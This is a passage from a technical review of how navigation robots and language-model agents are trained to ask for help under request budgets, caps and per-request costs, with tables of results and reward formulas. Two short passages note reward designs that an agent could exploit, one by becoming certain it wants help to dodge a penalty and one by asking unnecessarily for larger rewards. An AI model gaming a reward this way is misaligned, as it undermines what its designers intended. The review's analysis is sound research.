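| Request policy | Success in familiar buildings | Success in new buildings | Average distance from the goal at the end, new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.4% | 6.4% | 11.3 m |
| Learned | 52.1% | 34.5% | 5.7 m |
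| Teacher decides | 52.3% | 35.0% | 5.6 m |

The learned policy did almost as well as its teacher, although the teacher can see the map. It also did better than policies that used the same budget at the start of the episode or at random steps, so the timing of requests matters. Success more than quintupled in new buildings but less than doubled in familiar ones, where the robot already knew many of the routes.

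Matching the teacher doesn't make the policy optimal, because the teacher only follows rules of thumb. Nguyen and colleagues note that other settings gave a teacher that succeeded more often but was harder for the robot to imitate. A teacher's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a robot will gain from copying it.

They also trained robots with only some of the rules, to find out which ones mattered:

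| Teacher's rules | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Off the route by 2 m, or about to leave the goal | 30.4% | 8.5% |
| Off the route by 4 m, or about to leave the goal | 39.5% | 8.8% |
| Off the route by 8 m, or about to leave the goal | 30.7% | 5.6% |
| Confused, stuck, or requests to spare | 51.9% | 35.5% |
| All five rules | 52.1% | 34.5% |

The three rules about confusion, being stuck and spare requests do as well without the other two. They don't need a map, so the robot could follow them directly at test time without a request network. In this experiment, learning when to ask had no clear benefit over following three handwritten rules. The robot did one percentage point better in new buildings without the two map-based rules, but Nguyen and colleagues repeated only the evaluation with different random seeds, not the training, and a difference this small might disappear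 with retraining.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weakness of the map-based rules to the small number of buildings. Towards the end of training, the robot has memorised the training routes and rarely strays, so the teacher rarely tells it to ask. The robot then learns not to ask, which is the wrong behaviour in a new building. They expected these rules to be more useful in a larger simulator.

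They always tested the three successful rules together, so their results don't show how much the rule about spare requests adds. They also report no robot trained without the remaining budget as an input. Most of the benefit could come from asking when confused, with the budget acting only as a cutoff.

### Learning from reward under a cap

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to work out from its rewards whether an early request caused a late failure, whereas a robot trained by imitation doesn't, because its teacher labels every step. Without the remaining budget as an input, the agent would learn a single compromise policy and follow it no matter how many requests it had left.

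Lamb and colleagues write the total and remaining budget into the text that their language-model agents read at every turn. Their budgets limit tokens, tool calls or steps rather than requests for help, but their results show that telling the agent its budget isn't enough. An agent that had this information but was rewarded only for success and could overspend freely succeeded within the budget less often than agents trained with a penalty for overspending. With a help budget, refusing requests once the budget is used up can replace the penalty, because an agent that wastes its requests has to finish the task without help.

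Lamb and colleagues usually let their agents exceed the budget during training. An agent can still learn how to solve the task from an attempt that goes over budget, which is useful when few attempts succeed within it. With a help budget, the designer would answer extra requests during training and lower the agent's reward for making them. The designer could then refuse extra requests at test time, but an agent trained this way may have little practice continuing after a refusal.

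#### Removing the option to ask

Once an agent has no requests left, a designer can refuse further requests or remove asking from the agent's options, which is called masking. A policy network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Masking sets the score for asking to minus infinity, so the probability of asking becomes zero and the other probabilities grow in proportion. If an agent would ask with probability 0.5, go forward with 0.3 and turn left with 0.2, masking raises the probability of going forward to 0.6 and of turning left to 0.4.

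The training program has to apply the same mask when it learns from stored episodes. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) describes a planner that decides how much of a limited resource to use at each stage. The planner masks every amount larger than what remains, and it stores the remaining amount with each decision so that later training uses the correct mask. If a help-seeking agent's records left out the number of requests remaining, training could treat asking as possible when the agent had none left.

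*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues against letting an agent try forbidden actions and penalising it for them. Whether an action is allowed is certain, while rewards often depend on chance. An agent that receives both as a single number has to learn the rule from noisy data. The paper also cites a 2020 result by Huang and Ontañón that masking preserves the convergence of policy gradient methods, which are common reinforcement learning algorithms that directly adjust the probabilities of actions.

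Masking requests once none remain keeps the agent within its budget but doesn't teach it when to ask. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a controller may legally use the action "off" only a limited number of times. Reinforcement learning found no effective policy for this problem without a mask. The tested masks blocked "off" unless predicted consumption was above a threshold, so a handwritten rule determined which opportunities were good enough. A similar mask for a help-seeking agent would block requests unless the agent was sufficiently uncertain.

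#### Giving credit for a saved request

The shadow price of a request affects the agent's rewards only later, when it needs help and can't get it. In the five-junction example, an agent with one request and a gain of 0.6 at the first junction should wait, because a saved request is worth 0.742 on average. But even if it plays perfectly from then on, it gains less than 0.6 in about 17% of episodes. Waiting looks like a mistake in those episodes, so the agent needs many episodes to learn that waiting is better on average.

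The problem is worse early in training. An agent that has not yet learned to recognise a good opportunity might use its saved request at a random later junction, for an average gain of 0.5. At that stage, it does better by asking immediately, for a gain of 0.6. The agent can't learn to save a request until it has learned to use late requests well, but it gets no practice with them if it always asks early. A designer could probably reduce this problem by starting some training episodes halfway through with the full budget.

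Another solution is to work out the right decisions in hindsight and train the agent to imitate them. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) does this for an agent that has to remember intentions and can look up a calendar or a parcel's status only a limited number of times. One version learns from labels that record whether a check would improve the current decision. The other learns from the best schedule of checks for the whole episode within the budget, which a program calculates in hindsight. Only the second version is trained to skip a useful check in order to save the budget for a better one. At test time, the agent can't see the future, and a separate program enforces the limit. The same method could replace Nguyen and colleagues' handwritten teacher with one that accounts for the limit on requests, although the paper studies checks rather than requests for help.

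*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* also calculates good decisions and then trains a language model to copy them. The agents do household tasks in a text-based simulation and can call on a stronger model or a search procedure. Asking whenever the task looked difficult worked badly because the help only briefly made things easier. Soon after the agent took over again, it ran into difficulty and asked for more help. Nguyen and colleagues' confusion rule might cause the same problem if answers covered only one step.

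The method avoids this by using its table of transitions between states to test different costs per request until the expected number of requests matches the target. This takes minutes because the agent itself doesn't need retraining. With about one request per task, the resulting agent did about as well as one that received help at every step, or roughly eight times per task. However, the target is an average, so the agent can exceed it on individual tasks.

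### Recent agents with a hard cap

*Learning to Ask* is one of the few recent studies that train an agent under a hard cap on help requests. The agent, a small language model, solves mathematics and coding problems and may call a larger model at most once per problem. This cap alone wouldn't make the agent selective, since it could still call the larger model on every problem.

The small model first attempts each training problem 16 times without help. If it succeeds 12 times or fewer, the problem gets the label "call". The model then earns a reward for calling for help on these problems and for not calling on the others. A second small model learns to write the questions. In the final stage, the first model learns to use the answers, while the reward for following the labels continues to discourage unnecessary calls.

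After training, the model called for help on about 20% of problems in MATH500, a relatively easy set, and on 85% of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Before training, it had called less often on harder problems. In one coding test, the small model solved 28.2% of the unaltered problems alone and 42.3% with its one call to the larger model, while the larger model alone solved 52.3%. Over the whole test, which also included problems with planted passwords, the small model with its one call required about a sixth as much larger-model use as giving every problem to the larger model.

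The labels measure how much the small model needs help, not the value of a request. If a problem is too hard for both models, its label is still "call", although the call will probably be wasted. The model can call only once, so it never has to divide several requests over a long task, a problem that *Learning to Ask* leaves to future work.

*EAPO* (2025) limits help during training without capping the number of requests. At training step s, an expert's reply reaches the model with probability 1/s, so at step 100 the model receives about one reply in a hundred. The model learns to continue without an answer, as it would have to under a cap, but it can't learn to save requests because the chance of a reply doesn't depend on how many it has made.

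Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) applied a hard cap without training the agents for it. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, they told eight language models in customer service how many questions they could ask and refused any beyond that. Without a cap, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. With caps of one to three, they kept 86–94% of their task reward, although they could probably have earned some of it without asking anything. The caps reduced the burden on the user by 36–73%, using a measure that gave extra weight to questions that were hard to read or unnecessary. Simply instructing the models to ask sparingly reduced it by about 16%.

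Researchers do not seem to have trained any embodied agent in 2025 or 2026 under a hard cap on help during a task. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) uses the word "budget", but its agent can exceed the budget for a penalty. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a simulated robot arm a nominal budget for guidance while it learns. Even the version that always asked used only 27% of this budget on average, so the limit probably had little effect on its behaviour.

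## Training an agent that pays for each request

An agent that is penalized for each request doesn't need a teacher to show it when to ask. The designer adds asking to the agent's list of actions, such as turning left or going forward, and gives each request a negative reward. Reinforcement learning then treats asking like any other action.

Several of these systems use an actor-critic method, which trains two networks together. The actor gives each action a probability, and the critic predicts the total reward still to come. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 points, and the agent loses 0.05 points for asking, then completes a task worth 1 point. The total of 0.95 exceeds the prediction, so training makes asking more likely in similar situations. If the agent asks and then fails, its total is −0.05, which is below the prediction, and asking becomes less likely.

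### What a question must achieve in DialFRED

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DialFRED*, trained an agent this way for simulated household tasks, such as going to the kitchen table and picking up a knife. The agent can ask where an object is, what it looks like or which way to turn. A program with access to the simulator's data answers. The reward has four parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
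| Completing the task | +1 |
| Each step | −0.01 |
| Each question | −0.05 |
| Each invalid question | −0.1 |

A question is invalid if the helper can't answer it, for example because it is about an object unrelated to the task. Gao and colleagues write that they "add" this penalty, which suggests that an invalid question carries a total penalty of 0.15.

Ignoring discounting, which also affects when an agent asks, a valid question pays for itself if

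(increase in the chance of success) + 0.01 × (steps saved) > 0.05

The question therefore has to raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points or save more than five steps. A combination also works, since three percentage points and three steps are together worth 0.06. The risk of an invalid question increases the benefit each answer has to bring. If a quarter of the agent's questions are invalid, the average cost is 0.075 per question, but only three quarters of them get an answer, so each answer has to be worth 0.1.

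The agent consists of two networks, a questioner that asks questions and a performer that acts. The questioner could ask a question at the start and again after every five steps. In rooms that were new to the agent, the performer succeeded in 18.3% of tasks without questions and in 33.6% with the trained questioner, which asked an average of 0.71 questions per task. With slightly more questions, chosen at random, it succeeded in 27.9%. When the performer received every relevant answer at the start, an average of 3.24 per task, its success rate was 32.0%, no higher than with the trained questioner.

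The same cost also led the agent to change its questions when the answers became less useful. When the helper withheld half its answers about location, the share of questions about location fell from 65% to 47%, and the share about direction rose from 21% to 38%.

### One question on average in Just Ask

Chi and colleagues' agent follows written directions through a building and can ask only what to do next. When it asks, it stays where it is and the helper names the next move on the shortest route. Success earns 2 points and failure loses 2. They tested penalties of 0.1 to 0.5 points per question. Dividing these by the 4-point difference between success and failure, as for DialFRED, shows that a question had to raise the chance of success by 2.5 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the penalty, to be worth asking.

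They report a gain of at least 15 percentage points with one question on average. None of their reinforcement learning agents averaged exactly one question per episode in new buildings. The closest averaged 0.85 questions and gained 12.7 points over the agent that couldn't ask, while the next averaged 1.41 and gained 20.5. Linear interpolation between the two gives about 15 points for one question, so the claim is approximately correct.

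A much simpler agent did slightly better. It received help whenever its two most probable moves had similar probabilities, and it gained 16.2 points with 0.96 questions, although nobody had trained it to ask. The agent trained with reinforcement learning did better when the helper made mistakes. With 30% of answers wrong, the simple agent's success rate fell from 80.7% to 61.9%. The trained agent stayed at 73.2% but asked 3.55 questions instead of 1.92. Wrong answers probably lead the agent into more situations where it needs help, so a fixed penalty per question doesn't keep the number of questions steady when the helper gets worse.

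### Several kinds of request at one cost

Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2022), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, let a navigation agent request a description of its current location, a description of the goal, or a nearer subgoal to reach first. The agent loses 0.01 points for every request and every move. When it stops, it also loses one point for each move that still separates it from the goal.

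All the costs are therefore in the same unit. A request adds so little that it lowers the total cost if it saves more than one move, or if it brings the agent's final position more than a hundredth of a move closer to the goal on average.

The navigation network first learned from detailed lists of nearby rooms and objects. The agent then received only sparse lists, to simulate worse perception in a real home, but could ask for the missing details. In new buildings, it succeeded in 3.0% of tasks without help and 19.8% with help. In known buildings with new kinds of objects, it succeeded in 16.4% without help and 78.2% with help. Across all tasks, it averaged 4.8 requests and 11.1 moves per episode.

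To check that the agent had learned when to ask, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé compared it with one that made the same average number of each kind of request. The comparison agent also asked about the goal first, but it made its other requests at random times. It succeeded in only 12.7% of tasks in new buildings. The trained agent also asked for about 3.5 times as many subgoals in new buildings as it did in tasks with new objects in known buildings, although the penalty for each request was the same.

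### Charging for the human's share of the work

In Igbinedion (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, a request hands the controls to a person for one step. The robot knows the coordinates of its destination but has to find a way there. A separate network decides at each step whether the robot or the person should act. When the person acts, the penalty is

weight × uncertainty × (human actions ÷ all actions so far)

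The penalty rises with the share of the work the person has already done. It falls again as the robot acts alone, even if the robot is wandering.

The uncertainty term is more peculiar. Certainty is the difference between the probability of asking and the probability of acting alone, and uncertainty is one minus that difference. Suppose the weight is 1 and the person has made half the moves. If the network asks with probability 0.6, the penalty is 0.4. If it asks with probability 0.99, the penalty is only 0.01. A network could therefore avoid nearly all of the penalty by becoming certain that it wants help. The results suggest that it did not fully exploit this, because higher weights did reduce human control:

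| Weight of the penalty | Share of human control | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0% | 52.3% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | 30.0% | 90.6% |
| 0 | 71.4% | 95.9% |

The helper in these experiments was a program that followed the shortest path. Igbinedion also tried the system, without further training, with a real person in a simulated university building. The robot reached its goal in 13 of 14 episodes with the person making 23% of the moves, and in only one when it acted alone. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the person knew the building.

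### A normalised cost for advice from a stronger model

Sowietzki and colleagues' controller, which decides when a cheap language model consults a stronger one, learns from finished tasks. Each task receives the score

G = Y − λ × (c̄ / Δ) × N

Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and N is the number of consultations. c̄ is the average price of one consultation in dollars, and Δ is the average amount spent per task when the cheap model consults at every opportunity. The designer chooses λ.

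The division by Δ is needed because dollars and solved tasks have no common unit. The ratio c̄ / Δ is the cost of one consultation as a fraction of the cost of constant consultation. This makes λ roughly the penalty for constant consultation, measured in solved tasks. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for consulting throughout a task is about a tenth of a solved task.

For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, c̄ was $0.049 and Δ was $0.166, which gives a penalty of about 0.029 per consultation, so advice has to raise the chance of success by about 2.9 percentage points to offset it. The required increase was 2.4 points for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.9 points for the telecoms customer service tasks in τ²-bench. The same λ can therefore work for three kinds of task with different prices. However, if the provider halves all its prices, c̄ and Δ both halve and the penalty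 stays the same. A designer who wants the agent to ask more when advice becomes cheaper has to lower λ.

| Tasks | Cheap model alone | Random consultation | Learned consultation | Stronger model alone | Learned consultation's cost as a share of the stronger model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18.0% | 28.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% | 48% |
| Terminal-Bench | 21.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% | 51.3% | 41% |
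| τ²-bench | 72.5% | 85.8% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 35% |

The learned controller closed between 44% and 81% of the gap between the two models at less than half the stronger model's cost. Its timing mattered most on SWE-bench, where the controller beat random consultation by 20 points with only slightly more consultations. On Terminal-Bench, the difference of 4 points is within the variation between repeated runs, and a fixed schedule did equally well. Sowietzki and colleagues suggest that learned timing helps most when tasks have similar decision points.

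### The size of the cost

The cost has to be in the same units as the task reward, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the reward scale. A cost of 0.1 per question corresponds to 2.5 percentage points of success in Just Ask but would correspond to 10 percentage points in DialFRED.

Additional rewards can make the cost harder to interpret. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé also reward their agent immediately for getting closer to the goal, but this reward changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Chi and colleagues penalize their agent for straying from the route. The total penalty depends on the path the agent takes, so it can change how many questions are worth asking.

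A designer can choose a sensible cost by copying it from another action that provides information. *Learning to Trust* (2025) does this in RockSample, a standard test problem in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. Asking for a suggestion costs one point, the same as using the rover's sensor. The agents rarely asked helpers whose suggestions were poor, because the information wasn't worth a point.

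If the cost is too low, the agent asks constantly. Gao and colleagues reduced the cost of a question in DialFRED from 0.05 to 0.002, reduced the penalty for invalid questions, and let the questioner ask at every step. The average rose from 0.71 questions per task to 21.39, while success in new rooms rose only from 33.6% to 34.7%. The lower cost probably explains most of the increase in questions, since five times as many opportunities to ask would account for only about 3.5 questions per task at the old rate.

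A small penalty per request also does little to correct an agent that overestimates the value of help. When Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé let their agent ask for subgoals of subgoals, it made 4.5 subgoal requests per episode for new objects instead of 1.0, with almost no change in success. They attribute this to a critic that predicted too much reward after such requests. The penalty for the 3.5 extra requests totaled only 0.035 points, which did little to discourage them.

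If the cost is too high, the agent may give up. When Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé raised the cost of each request and each move to 0.5, the agent stopped immediately in every episode and failed every task. A perfect navigator would have gained by moving, since each correct move costs 0.5 and saves a point at the end. But if every wrong move adds a point, moving is worthwhile only for an agent that moves correctly more than three quarters of the time.

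### Fewer requests but not better ones

A higher cost should make an agent keep its most valuable requests and drop the rest. In the five-junction example, requests gain 0.7 points each on average at a cost of 0.4, and 0.9 at a cost of 0.8. The published results don't show this pattern. The last column below divides the gain in success over the unaided agent by the number of requests:

| Agent and cost | Requests per episode | Success | Percentage points gained per request |
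|---|---|---|---|
| Just Ask, new buildings, 0.1 | 1.92 | 73.2% | 13.6 |
| Just Ask, new buildings, 0.2 | 1.59 | 71.0% | 15.0 |
| Just Ask, new buildings, 0.3 | 1.41 | 67.6% | 14.5 |
| Just Ask, new buildings, 0.4 | 0.85 | 59.8% | 14.9 |
| Just Ask, new buildings, 0.5 | 0.15 | 49.4% | 15.3 |
| Model consultation, SWE-bench, λ = 0.10 | 2.78 | 48.0% | 10.8 |
| Model consultation, SWE-bench, λ = 0.35 | 2.03 | 34.0% | 7.9 |
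| Model consultation, SWE-bench, λ = 0.50 | 1.55 | 29.3% | 7.3 |

In Just Ask, a question was worth about 15 points at almost every per-question cost, so the agents with higher costs asked less without becoming much more selective. In Sowietzki and colleagues' system, the consultations that remained at higher costs were worth less. Using the λ = 0.10 controller on a random 73% of tasks and allowing no consultation on the rest would take the same number of consultations as the λ = 0.35 controller, but succeed about 40% of the time instead of 34%.

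A similar calculation applies to Igbinedion's robot. If the robot used the policy with a weight of 0.5 in 42% of episodes and had no human help in the others, it would need about as much human control as it does under the policy with a weight of 1.0. It would succeed in about 68% of episodes instead of 62%.

A policy that is optimal for its cost can't do worse than such a mixture, so these high-cost policies were probably not optimal. The argument is weaker for Igbinedion's robot, because its penalty isn't a fixed amount per request. The high-cost policies may be suboptimal because the agents can't recognise their best opportunities to ask for help, or because a high cost interferes with learning.

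*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in a small language model that loses some reward when it requests outside information. Training compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average for several attempts. Suppose three attempts succeed with small deductions and score 0.95, while a fourth succeeds using help that carries a larger deduction and scores 0.6. The average is about 0.86, so training makes the fourth attempt less probable even though its answer was correct. The model may then lose a skill it needs for harder problems.

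### Learning to use help before paying for it

Early in training, an agent may not know how to use an answer. Asking then loses points without improving the result, so training makes the agent ask less often. If the agent later becomes able to use answers, it may by then ask too rarely to discover that asking has become worthwhile. This problem follows from how the algorithms work, and it probably matters less when the helper names the next move or takes the controls, because the agent has nothing to interpret.

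The usual remedy is to teach the agent to use help before penalizing its requests. Gao and colleagues trained DialFRED's performer with all possible questions and answers, and trained the questioner to copy questions that people had chosen. They then froze the performer's network, so that the value of an answer wouldn't keep changing, and started penalizing the questioner for each question. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé also trained their navigation network in advance, because they assume the agent and helper need some shared knowledge before requests can be useful.

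How often the agent asks can still change after this preparation. The model in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* first learned from examples that each contained a single query, but during reinforcement learning it began to make several queries per problem, reasoning on its own between them.

Another remedy is to make some of the agent's decisions random, so that it still gets data on the results of consulting even when it would otherwise not consult. Sowietzki and colleagues' controller made 40% of its decisions at random at the start of training, and this share fell gradually to 10%. But random choices can't make the cheap model follow advice. On SWE-bench, ignored advice was the main problem in 58% of the remaining failures, and the system had paid for that advice anyway.

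### Charging according to whether the question was needed

Some recent systems avoid a uniform cost by rewarding good questions. *PACT* (2026), a system for household robots, judges each decision separately. With a cost c per question, the rewards are:

| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| Robot doesn't ask | −1 | 1 |

If the question is needed with probability p, asking earns p − c on average and not asking earns 1 − 2p. Leaving aside effects on later decisions, the robot should ask when p exceeds (1 + c)/3. At a cost of 0.2, it should ask when the question is at least 40% likely to be needed. Even at a cost of zero, it should ask only when p exceeds 1/3, because acting alone correctly also earns a point. This reward gives the robot immediate feedback, but someone has to decide in each training case whether the question was needed.

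*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a similar approach for database and programming tasks. It scores each question immediately, then scores how much of the missing information the agent obtained by the end. A further condition prevents the agent from earning reward by never asking. After training, agents asked more relevant questions, covered a larger share of the missing information with them, and completed more tasks.

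Rewarding useful requests can make asking too attractive. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot exploring an area earns 1 point for making progress. If it asks for help and a person's intervention leads to progress, it earns at least 6 points. It loses a point if the intervention doesn't help, or if nobody responds to its request and it makes progress anyway. A robot that could explore well alone would therefore earn more by asking, as long as someone kept responding usefully.

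### Finding a cost that gives the right number of requests

A designer who wants a particular number of requests can't tell in advance which cost will produce it, so the usual solution is to train an agent at each of several costs and pick one afterwards. The costs tried may not include one that gives the desired number. In Just Ask, raising the cost from 0.4 to 0.5 reduced the average in new buildings from 0.85 questions per episode to 0.15, so a designer who wanted half a question would have to train more agents at costs in between. The earlier study of human-in-the-loop robots found no penalty that led to two expert calls, which shows that a finer search may also fail.

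Differences between training runs can hide the effect of the cost. In familiar buildings, Chi and colleagues' agent succeeded 69.0% of the time and asked 0.84 questions on average when each question cost 0.2. When each question cost 0.3, it succeeded slightly more often, 70.4% of the time, and asked 0.74 questions on average.

The effect of raising the fee also depends on how high it already is. Wang and colleagues calculate when an agent should stop searching for an answer itself and ask a person. In their example, it should ask immediately if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Raising the fee from 3 to 8 therefore adds two searches, while raising it from 8 to 60 adds only three.

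Sowietzki and colleagues recorded whether each task succeeded and when the model consulted, so they could test other per-request costs without running more training tasks. They recalculated the scores for each new λ and derived a new controller from them, which is how they produced the λ = 0.35 and λ = 0.50 controllers. The records still reflect the consultations that the λ = 0.10 controller made, which may be one reason the new controllers used advice less efficiently. Training each controller separately would test this.

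The number of requests also depends on which tasks the designer trains on. Before training their controller for Terminal-Bench, Sowietzki and colleagues removed the tasks that neither model had solved in six trial runs. They kept such tasks in the test, 15 out of 50. The controller therefore learned the value of advice only on tasks that at least one model could solve, and they note that this may have led it to consult more often on the harder test tasks.

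## Free allowances and rising charges

A designer who can't find a cost that gives the right number of requests can change how the charge works instead. The designer can make the first few requests free, make each request cost more than the last, or combine a cost with a cap. A training program can also adjust a flat cost until the average number of requests meets a target.

The five-junction example shows how these shapes differ. Each agent below follows the best rule for its own limit:

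| Limit | No request | One | Two or more | Average requests | Average gain before charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one, no charge | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| At most one, at a cost of 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 0.65, then 0.85, then 1.05 | 20% | 58% | 22% | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 for every request | 33% | 41% | 26% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| One free, then 0.8 for each | 0% | 61% | 39% | 1.49 | 1.21 |

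The rising charge gives nearly the same average number of requests and the same gain as the flat cost of 0.8, but it spreads the requests more evenly over episodes. It also rules out a third request, because the third costs 1.05 and no request gains more than 1 point. Any charge that rises above the largest possible gain limits the number of requests in this way.

Adding a per-request cost to a cap removes the least valuable requests. With a cap alone, the agent always uses its request. With an added cost of 0.5, it makes no request in 12% of episodes and loses only 0.04 points of gain on average.

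A free request has a shadow price because, once the agent uses it, the next request carries a charge. At the first junction, an agent with one free request should use it only for a gain above 0.696. Under a strict cap of one request, the threshold is higher, at 0.742, because the agent can't make another request later. The shadow price of a free request can never exceed the charge for a paid one.

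### A free allowance for questions

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues trained a simulated robot under a free allowance. In their task, Ask-to-Act, a user asks for "the cup" in a home with several cups, and the robot has to find out which one by exploring and asking yes-or-no questions. The reward at each step is

10 × success + 2.5 × subgoal + r × useful question − 0.05 × question over budget − 0.01

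Each named event counts as 1 if it happens at that step and 0 otherwise. K is the smallest number of questions that identifies the right object, and r is 1/K, so a full set of useful questions earns 1 point. The budget B is the number of questions the robot may ask before the 0.05 charge starts. A useful question within the allowance therefore raises the robot's score, and one that isn't useful lowers it by only the 0.01 for the step.

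Ramrakhya and colleagues trained separate policies with budgets of K, K+1, K+2 and K+4. Policies with larger budgets succeeded more often but also asked more questions relative to K. The size of the effect is surprising because four more free questions save the robot at most 0.2 points, a fiftieth of the reward for success. The charge for extra questions may have had more influence early in training, when the robot rarely earned the larger rewards.

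K comes from ground truth. A language model with access to the simulator's data lists the best sequences of questions for each task, which also gives the number of questions the task needs. A designer would not have this number for a real home and would have to estimate it or give every task the same allowance.

The robot isn't told K either. Suppose it knows only that K is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and that the budget is K. Its first question is within the allowance, but its second has a one-in-four chance of exceeding it, so the expected charge for the second is 0.0125 points. The expected charge rises to 0.025 for the third question, 0.0375 for the fourth and 0.05 for the fifth. A robot that can't tell how ambiguous its task is therefore faces a rising expected charge under a free allowance of this kind.

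The main policy succeeded in 89.8% of tasks in new scenes and asked 2.6 times the minimum number of questions, K. The default budget is K, and the paper gives no other budget for these results, so the policy probably had an allowance of K and exceeded it. This is weak evidence about free allowances in general, because the charge was so small. On a task with a K of 2, a robot that asks 2.6 times the minimum asks about three extra questions and loses 0.16 points for them. An extra question makes up for its charge and the step penalty if it raises the chance of success by 0.6 percentage points.

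The average also doesn't show how unevenly the robot asked. Ramrakhya and colleagues report an efficiency score that gives a successful episode 1 point if the robot asks only the K relevant questions, and at most 0.5 if it is off by one or more. The score averaged 0.632 over all episodes, or about 0.70 per successful episode, so the robot must have asked exactly the minimum number of questions in at least 41% of the successful episodes. Much of the excess came from long runs of questions in other episodes. In a harder set of tasks, the robot sometimes asked more than ten questions. A flat charge of 0.05 per question does little to stop such a run, since ten extra questions reduce the reward by only half a point.

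The reward for useful questions probably mattered more than the budget. When a policy was trained with rewards for subgoals but not for useful questions, it asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions and succeeded in only 34.9% of tasks. A robot that couldn't ask questions did about as well, at 33.7%.

### A rising charge with a cap

*AVLEN* (Paul, Roy-Chowdhury and Cherian, 2022) combines a rising charge with a limit of three requests per episode. The agent searches a simulated home for an object that makes a sound, such as a creaking chair, and the sound may stop before the agent gets there. When it asks for help, a program describes in ordinary language the next part of the shortest route, and the agent follows the description for three steps.

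The charge for the k-th request, with a limit of K requests and ν steps per answer, is

- k × (1.2 − e^−ν) / ν, if k is less than K
- 1.2 − e^−k, if k is K or more

With K and ν both set to 3, the charges are:

| Request | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.19 |

The first part of the penalty makes each request harder to justify than the last, which is meant to keep the agent from relying on its helper. The second part is meant to discourage requests beyond the limit, but it stays nearly flat at about 1.2 after the third request. Reaching the object earns 10 points and each move towards it earns 1. Two good moves that the agent wouldn't otherwise have made are therefore worth more than the penalty, so the penalty alone could not enforce a limit of three.

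Paul and colleagues describe three requests as the "softly" allowed number when they explain the reward, but as a maximum in their experiments. If the helper refuses a fourth request, the nearly flat part of the schedule applies only to the third.

A second charge applies when the agent asks again too soon. If it asks j steps after its previous request, and j is below a set limit τ, it loses a further 0.5/j points, which is 0.5 points after one step and 0.1 after five. This discourages the agent from asking repeatedly before it has made progress by itself.

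Like the shadow price under a cap, this charge rises as the agent uses requests, but it doesn't fall as the episode nears its end. In AVLEN, the charge for the third request is 1.15 points whether the agent makes it early or in its last few steps. The agent also needs a count of its past requests. Its request policy receives recent observations and an estimate of where the sound comes from, but no explicit count, so it would have to infer one from memory.

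The results depend heavily on what kind of answer the agent receives. These are success rates in new homes, with sounds that the agent did or didn't hear in training:

| When the agent asks | Directions in words, familiar sounds | Directions in words, new sounds | Exact moves, familiar sounds | Exact moves, new sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.5% | 23.5% | 39.8% | 29.6% |
| When its two best moves are close | 34.2% | 24.9% | 41.3% | 31.4% |
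| Learned under the rising charge | 36.1% | 26.2% | 48.2% | 36.7% |

An earlier agent that never asked for help succeeded in 33.9% of episodes with familiar sounds and 24.8% with new ones, so asking for verbal directions at random was worse than not asking. The agent that did ask often misread the directions. In a separate test, it got the first three moves right only 45% of the time. Good timing mattered more when the agent could use the answer, as the learned policy's lead over the uncertainty rule grew from about 1–2 percentage points to 5–7 when the helper supplied the moves themselves.

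Paul and colleagues also tested limits of zero to five requests with new sounds. As the limit increased, a score combining success and route directness rose for the learned policy but fell quickly for random requests. They did not train an agent with a flat charge or with only a cap, so the results don't show whether the rising charge helped.

### No charge for a good guess

*CAVEN* (Liu, Paul and colleagues, 2023) kept this formula but lowered the maximum charge from 1.2 to 0.6 points. As well as asking for directions, the agent can now predict its next few moves and ask whether they are right. The helper says yes if they are, and otherwise says no and gives directions.

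The rising charge applies to direct requests and wrong guesses, because both make the helper work out directions. The only charge a correct guess can incur is the one for asking again too soon. The budget likewise allows the agent to receive directions only twice per episode, whether it asks for them or guesses wrongly.

The exemption had a large effect. With new sounds, the agent's success rate varied as follows:

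| Ways to ask | Charge for a correct guess, compared with a wrong one | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests only | none possible | 31.1% |
| Direct requests and guesses | the same | 32.1% |
| Direct requests and guesses | half | 36.5% |
| Direct requests and guesses | none | 42.0% |

When the charge was the same for correct and wrong guesses, the ability to guess added only one percentage point. Liu and colleagues think the difference in charges encourages the agent to predict its route more accurately. Lower charges for questions may also have led it to contact the helper more often, but the researchers don't report how often it did so under the other charges.

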